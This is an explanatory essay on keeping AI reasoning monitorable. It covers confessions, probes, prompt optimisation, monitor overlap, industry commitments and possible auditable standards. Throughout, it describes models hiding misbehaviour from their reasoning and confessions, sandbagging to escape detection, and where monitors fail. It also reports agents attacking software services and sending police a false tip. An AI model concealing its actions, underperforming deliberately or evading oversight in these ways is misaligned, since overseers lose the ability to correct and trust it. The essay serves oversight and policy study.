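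OpenAI reports that across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have concealed 22% of its misbehaviour (4.4 ÷ 20). Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, who ran the experiments, also report that honesty improved only modestly with training, so the model was probably willing to admit a good deal before training.

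A model can't confess to an influence it doesn't detect, such as a patient's guess that made one diagnosis seem more likely. A model that is hiding something may also lie in its confession. The reward for honesty discourages lying only where the grader can find out what happened, and developers most need confessions where it can't. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that how readily models disclose failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, so later training could undo the benefit.

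Models may also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), one Llama model admitted to each of four traits it had never been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. At the Llama model's rate, a company whose agents were mostly honest would spend most of its time investigating confessions on false ones.

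Training on more specific self-knowledge looks promising. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studied models that had learned broad bad habits from narrow examples. A model trained on obvious lies, such as the moon being made of cheese, could report that it gave false information in general. An auditor wouldn't learn that from the training data alone. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to new kinds of cases. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

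### Improving the prompt instead of the weights

Another proposal would keep some of what a model learns in readable form from the start. In prompt optimisation, the model's weights stay fixed. A language model rewrites the instructions given to the model based on how well attempts scored, and keeps the versions that earn more reward. Any trick found this way has to be written into the instructions, usually in plain English.

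Researchers compared prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning in three settings where a model could earn reward dishonestly. In one, the model earned more reward for agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users and correcting those of sceptical users. The optimised prompt told the model to check each user's history for signs of trust, then confirm or debunk the belief. Models trained by reinforcement learning behaved similarly but very rarely wrote that they were treating the two groups differently. The researchers could also delete the dishonest instructions from the prompt and keep the useful ones, which generally reduced the cheating.

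A person can read one optimised prompt carefully, which is impossible with the thousands of chains of thought in a single training step. But in two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Some skills may be too hard to put into instructions. The prompt may also fail to mention a trick that the model already uses without being told. For now, the method is probably most useful for searching a training environment for exploits before reinforcement learning begins. It can't show what a finished model is thinking during a particular task.

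### Do they fail on the same cases?

Suppose reading the chain of thought misses 20 of 100 bad cases and a probe misses 30. Using both would miss about 6 cases if their failures are unrelated, but could miss all 20 if the same cases are hard for both. The probe's score is the same either way, so developers need to know which cases it catches.

A tool used alongside the chain of thought also needs different strengths from one that replaces it. The first is useful if it catches some of the 20 cases that the reader misses, while a replacement has to catch the 80 that the reader catches.

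Action monitoring is a useful addition to reading a model's reasoning because it doesn't depend on what the model writes, as Astra's wordless attacks showed, but it is a poor replacement when judging a case depends on knowing the model's motive. NLAs can add evidence of suspicions that a model leaves out of its reasoning, but they also missed suspicions that Claude had written down in the blackmail test. Chains of thought and activation tools both have trouble revealing subtle influences on an answer, so combining them may help less with those influences than their separate scores suggest.

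Confessions probably fail in the same cases as the chain of thought more often than the other tools do, because the same model writes both. A model that can keep a plan out of its reasoning might also keep it out of a confession. The separate reward for confessions may reduce this overlap, but the published averages don't show how often a model confesses to something it concealed in its reasoning. OpenAI could report that figure from tests it has already run.

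Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the most serious problem that these methods can all miss. Actions don't reveal it, Astra can keep it out of its reasoning when told to, and a sandbagging model has a reason not to confess. Activations are the most promising way left to detect it, since the model may have to represent the right answer in order to avoid giving it. But the model could also avoid computing the right answer at all, and then its activations wouldn't contain it.

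### A fair test of a replacement

Researchers could plant several kinds of misbehaviour in long agent tasks and keep the cases that a monitor catches only when it can read the reasoning. They could then give the monitor actions, activations and confessions together, without the reasoning, and measure how many of these cases it catches at the same rate of false alarms.

The test needs a second version of the model that can misbehave in the same ways while writing little or nothing. Hiding the written reasoning from the monitor would not be enough, because the text would still affect the model's activations and an NLA might succeed by reproducing the reasoning it was supposed to replace. Astra's ability to solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning makes this test more practical than it was a year ago.

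The researchers should report each kind of misbehaviour separately. If the combination caught 190 of 200 destructive actions but only 30 of 200 cases of sandbagging, the average of 55% would hide how much worse it did on sandbagging. The people who build the tools shouldn't know in advance what they will have to find, and some of the cases should come from ordinary training, because planted motives may be unusually easy to detect. The researchers should also repeat the test after telling the model about every tool in use. The combination would make up for the lost text only if it still caught about as many cases of each kind as a monitor reading the original reasoning.

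## Can developers be held to readable reasoning?

No other method can yet replace readable reasoning, so overseers depend on developers' continued willingness to keep it. Keeping it might mean a less efficient design, slower progress, or a larger computing bill from using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Developers have said several times that they want to keep reasoning readable, but most of these statements leave each company free to stop.

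### Who gains from readable reasoning?

A company that switches to faster, denser reasoning gets all of the extra performance but bears only part of the harm. For that company, the calculation is roughly

net gain from switching = extra performance − lost debugging value − own share of the wider harm

Suppose each of five companies would earn 3 points of profit by switching away from readable reasoning, but every switch would cost all five companies 1 point each by making serious accidents more likely. If readable reasoning has no debugging value, a company that switches alone gains 3 − 1 = 2 points. If all five switch, each ends up with 3 − 5 = −2 points. They would all do better under a norm against switching, but each would be tempted to break it.

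If readable reasoning also saves each company 2.5 points by helping it find faults in its own models, switching alone brings 3 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5, so each company keeps its reasoning readable out of self-interest.

Readable reasoning seems to be of substantial value for debugging. Korbak and colleagues point out that it can reveal a broken test or a memorised answer. With Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost". Constantin gives a figure of 20% for the compute used to monitor its own systems. These monitors also read actions, but OpenAI would probably not use that much compute to read text it considered useless.

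This benefit varies between companies. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic didn't rely much on chain-of-thought monitorability in its risk report, so preserving it wasn't a top priority there. The benefit may also shrink as models do more reasoning without writing it down, because developers then learn less from the text. In the example, if the debugging value falls from 2.5 points to 1, switching becomes profitable again. Self-interest could therefore protect readable reasoning for now but stop protecting it as models become more capable.

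### What developers have promised

In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues, writing as individuals and not for their employers, asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release), and consider those results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

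Their advice on architecture is mild. Developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and should explain the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. A company could follow this advice and still build a model with unreadable reasoning. If it used the model only internally, it might never publish an explanation.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended four norms for the industry:

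- Develop monitorability evaluations and publish the results.
- "All else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".
- "All else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight.
- Treat monitorability as a key safety feature in decisions about algorithms, data and architectures.

The qualification "all else equal" makes the middle two much weaker, because few companies will want an unreadable design that has no advantage. The Forum goes a little further in one example, in which a developer rejects a change that would make the model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It doesn't say what to do about a change that would make the model much more capable but its reasoning moderately less legible, which is a harder choice and probably a more tempting one. It also says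 that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

OpenAI's rule against grading chains of thought is more specific. Pachocki writes that the company has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". Someone with access to the training system can check whether a grader saw the reasoning. OpenAI found its accidental breaches this way and kept the policy afterwards. But outsiders don't have that access, and the rule doesn't cover architecture or the indirect pressure from grading outputs.

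Some of these policies also make outside checks harder. Pachocki says a secondary reason for hiding o1-preview's reasoning was to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the text. The Forum declines to recommend publishing chains of thought because public attention might push developers to tidy them up. That concern is sensible, but when the reasoning is hidden, users must trust the company's account of it.

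With Astra, OpenAI made its most direct promise about monitorability. According to The Stack, the company said it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that the model's alignment carries over to new situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* points out that OpenAI didn't explain how it might define the limit. OpenAI also didn't say what evidence would justify exceeding that limit. If its monitors caught 90% of planted misbehaviour in one model and 75% in the next, nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

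### The September 2026 reaction as a test of the norm

The Information's report about Astra's design appeared on September 1, less than a week after METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the Hugging Face attack. Many researchers reacted as if OpenAI had broken a rule. In *Red Alert* (2026), Marcus wrote that the company was "poised to cross an AI safety redline". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the nonprofit Nightingale, called the lack of insight into models' reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face" (quoted in Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Critics feared that Astra would be hard to oversee and that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

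OpenAI corrected the impression that most of Astra's thinking was hidden. Pachocki gave his figure for computation depth, though Gizmodo notes that he didn't deny the use of recurrent depth. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that the company hadn't intended this.

The episode shows that the informal norm has some force. Within a day of a news report, the chief scientist of a leading company felt he had to disclose a technical fact about a secret design. Some OpenAI staff wanted a stronger norm. Jasmine Wang, who then worked there, called for companies to commit jointly to avoiding neuralese.

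But the norm took effect only because of a leak. It also had no agreed threshold, so people couldn't tell whether a second pass through the layers counted as a violation. A false alarm could itself do harm if competitors concluded that OpenAI had already abandoned readable reasoning and that they had to follow.

Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because they had neither Astra's weights nor its design. Pachocki's figure was relative to GPT-4, whose design OpenAI hasn't published either. AISI had early access to Astra but couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors work when the model acts as an agent. The policy writer Dean W. Ball compared the argument to a dispute over a public company's finances in a world without audited accounts. He wanted independent experts to examine companies' architectural decisions and report to the government and the public.

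Companies have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that publishing technical methods helps others build equally powerful models. A confidential audit would avoid much of this problem, because the auditor could confirm that a design stays within a limit without revealing how the design works.

### Pachocki's call for mandatory limits

Pachocki wants companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". He suggests outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. In his view, no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared limits exist, and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. He told reporters that OpenAI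 had been talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards".

His own essay shows why voluntary restraint might not last. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but he also says it is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He thinks the strongest argument for moving quickly is that defenders will need powerful AI to counter dangerous AI. Any company could use that argument to justify exempting itself. A mandatory limit would help because it would also apply to competitors, so a company might sincerely support a rule that it wouldn't follow alone.

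Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026. This suggests that competition doesn't always prevent voluntary slowdowns. However, the companies were responding to attacks that had already happened, and a gradual loss of readability may never give developers such an obvious reason to stop.

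### Winter's argument from accountability

*Suspicious Minds*, a Lawfare article by Winter and Cullen O'Keefe (2026), argues that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder to scrutinize. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the article cites incidents in which OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems and Anthropic agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

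If an AI agent sends the police a false tip, its reasoning could help a court or regulator decide who was responsible. The agent might have misunderstood its task, which might point to a careless developer. It might have followed a user's malicious instruction, which might point to the user. Or it might have known the tip was false and sent it anyway, which might point to a training problem that the developer should perhaps have caught. The message to the police could be identical in all three cases. Logs of the user's instructions would help show whether the user was responsible, but without the reasoning it would be hard to tell whether the agent had misunderstood its task or knew the tip was false.

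Accountability doesn't always require knowing why an agent acted as it did, however. Under strict liability, a party has to pay for certain harms even if nobody proves it was at fault. A legislature could apply this to developers whose agents cause damage, and victims would then not need the chain of thought as evidence of fault. But compensation wouldn't help a developer find out what to fix, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

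### Does any law require it?

No law or official standard appears to require developers to keep a model's reasoning readable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has related rules. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. Constantin says the report covers evaluations, safety measures and outside evaluators' reports, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation.

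This gives companies an official place to report a fall in monitorability, but reporting a fall is different from having to prevent one. Five samples also reveal little about rare problems. If 2% of an evaluation's cases showed a model hiding something, the chance that at least one would appear in the sample is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%

The EU's AI Act also requires logging for high-risk systems, so that people can monitor risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But a log could record everything an agent did without containing any readable reasoning.

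The British government promised in September 2026 to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements", but that the practices it develops with companies could later inform formal standards. Such standards might not specifically protect chains of thought. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A model with unreadable reasoning could still be monitorable under that definition if the other evidence were good enough.

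### What would an enforceable standard measure?

A standard for readable reasoning needs a quantity that an auditor can measure and a company can't easily manipulate. Three candidates are the depth of computation a model can do without text, its monitorability scores, and its time horizon without chain of thought.

Depth is the easiest to verify, because an auditor can calculate it from the model's design before training begins. Companies could game a depth limit by moving the hidden reasoning elsewhere, for instance by keeping each model within the limit but letting several models exchange vectors or store them as memories. The calculation would therefore have to cover the whole system. It would also have to use the largest number of passes through the layers that the company ever runs, rather than the number used in the test.

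A depth limit can also become outdated without anyone cheating. OpenAI found that models that predict text better can reason better without a chain of thought, so models of the same depth can do more of this reasoning as training improves. If Pachocki's figure is right, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra, even though AISI estimated Astra's no-CoT horizon at more than eight times its predecessor's.

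Monitorability scores are closer to what overseers care about. The datasets and code that Guan and colleagues released could serve as a common test, but a company could train on public questions, so an auditor would need to keep some questions secret. The auditor would also have to specify which monitor to use and how much reasoning the model does. Otherwise, a company could choose the setting that gives a passing score. For example, if the standard required 0.75, a company could pass by reporting a score of 0.85 at its model's highest reasoning effort, even if the model scored 0.65 at the effort most customers use.

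A required score would also encourage companies to train for it. This could help, since Bakker and Anwar found that rewarding informative reasoning helped monitors predict unsafe responses, even in models whose reasoning hadn't been degraded. But a company might instead train its model to write what the test's monitor looks for. The auditor could check for this by testing with monitors and kinds of misbehaviour that the developer hadn't seen.

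A limit on no-CoT horizons would address the risk that a model can do something dangerous without writing about it. A company would want a low result, and could get one by using a poor prompt or training the model to refuse to answer without reasoning first. The model might also underperform deliberately. The auditor would therefore need to try hard to get its best performance, including with filler tokens. Even an honest test might be inconclusive. Different reasonable ways of fitting Astra's results put its horizon at 9, 19 or 43 minutes, so whether it met a 20-minute limit would depend on the method. The limit would also need regular review, because a 20-minute task could become more dangerous as companies give agents more access.

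Any of these measures could quickly become outdated. OpenAI published a reassuring result on CoT controllability in March 2026, but it held for only six months. Most rules take longer than that to take effect, so a rule based on the result would probably have been outdated before it applied.

Cotra worries that people are discussing audits before there is anything well defined to audit. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove true or false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to a permanent pass mark, though it applies less to compulsory measurement, which could help to develop the methods. Korbak thinks most policies in this area involve complicated trade-offs, but sees no significant downside to developing measures of monitorability and using them in training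 and deployment decisions.

Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accidental grading suggests how outside checks could begin. OpenAI shared a draft with the reviewer, who said that crucial information was missing, and it then added answers to his most important questions. But it left out the scale of its reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive, and sometimes said that something was fine without sharing the evidence. An auditor with a legal right to see such information in confidence wouldn't have to rely on the company's goodwill.

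### Should a rule fix the architecture?

A ban on recurrent depth would be simple, but it would restrict a model's design rather than how much reasoning it can do before writing anything. It would prohibit a model that makes two passes through 22 layers but allow an ordinary one with 60 different layers, which can do more reasoning in sequence.

Requiring developers to keep today's design could also block safer ones. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that interpretability methods might one day match or exceed chain-of-thought monitoring. If they do, a model that reasons in vectors could be easier to oversee than one that reasons in English. A permanent ban on grading chains of thought could also rule out training like Bakker and Anwar's.

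The best argument for an architectural rule is that companies might otherwise increase hidden reasoning in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to stop. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but was worried about a slippery slope to many loops. A monitorability score might not show the damage until a company had spent heavily on training and had a strong reason to release the model anyway.

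A temporary limit on total hidden depth would deal with this better than a ban on one technique. It would treat extra layers and repeated layers alike, and an auditor could apply it before an expensive training run. Developers could exceed it if they showed, on tests they hadn't seen, that their other tools caught about as much planted misbehaviour as a monitor reading the reasoning. The limit should expire unless regulators renew it, so that they have to check whether depth is still a useful measure. Developers would still have to accept inspections, and a limit in only one country would not bind their competitors elsewhere.
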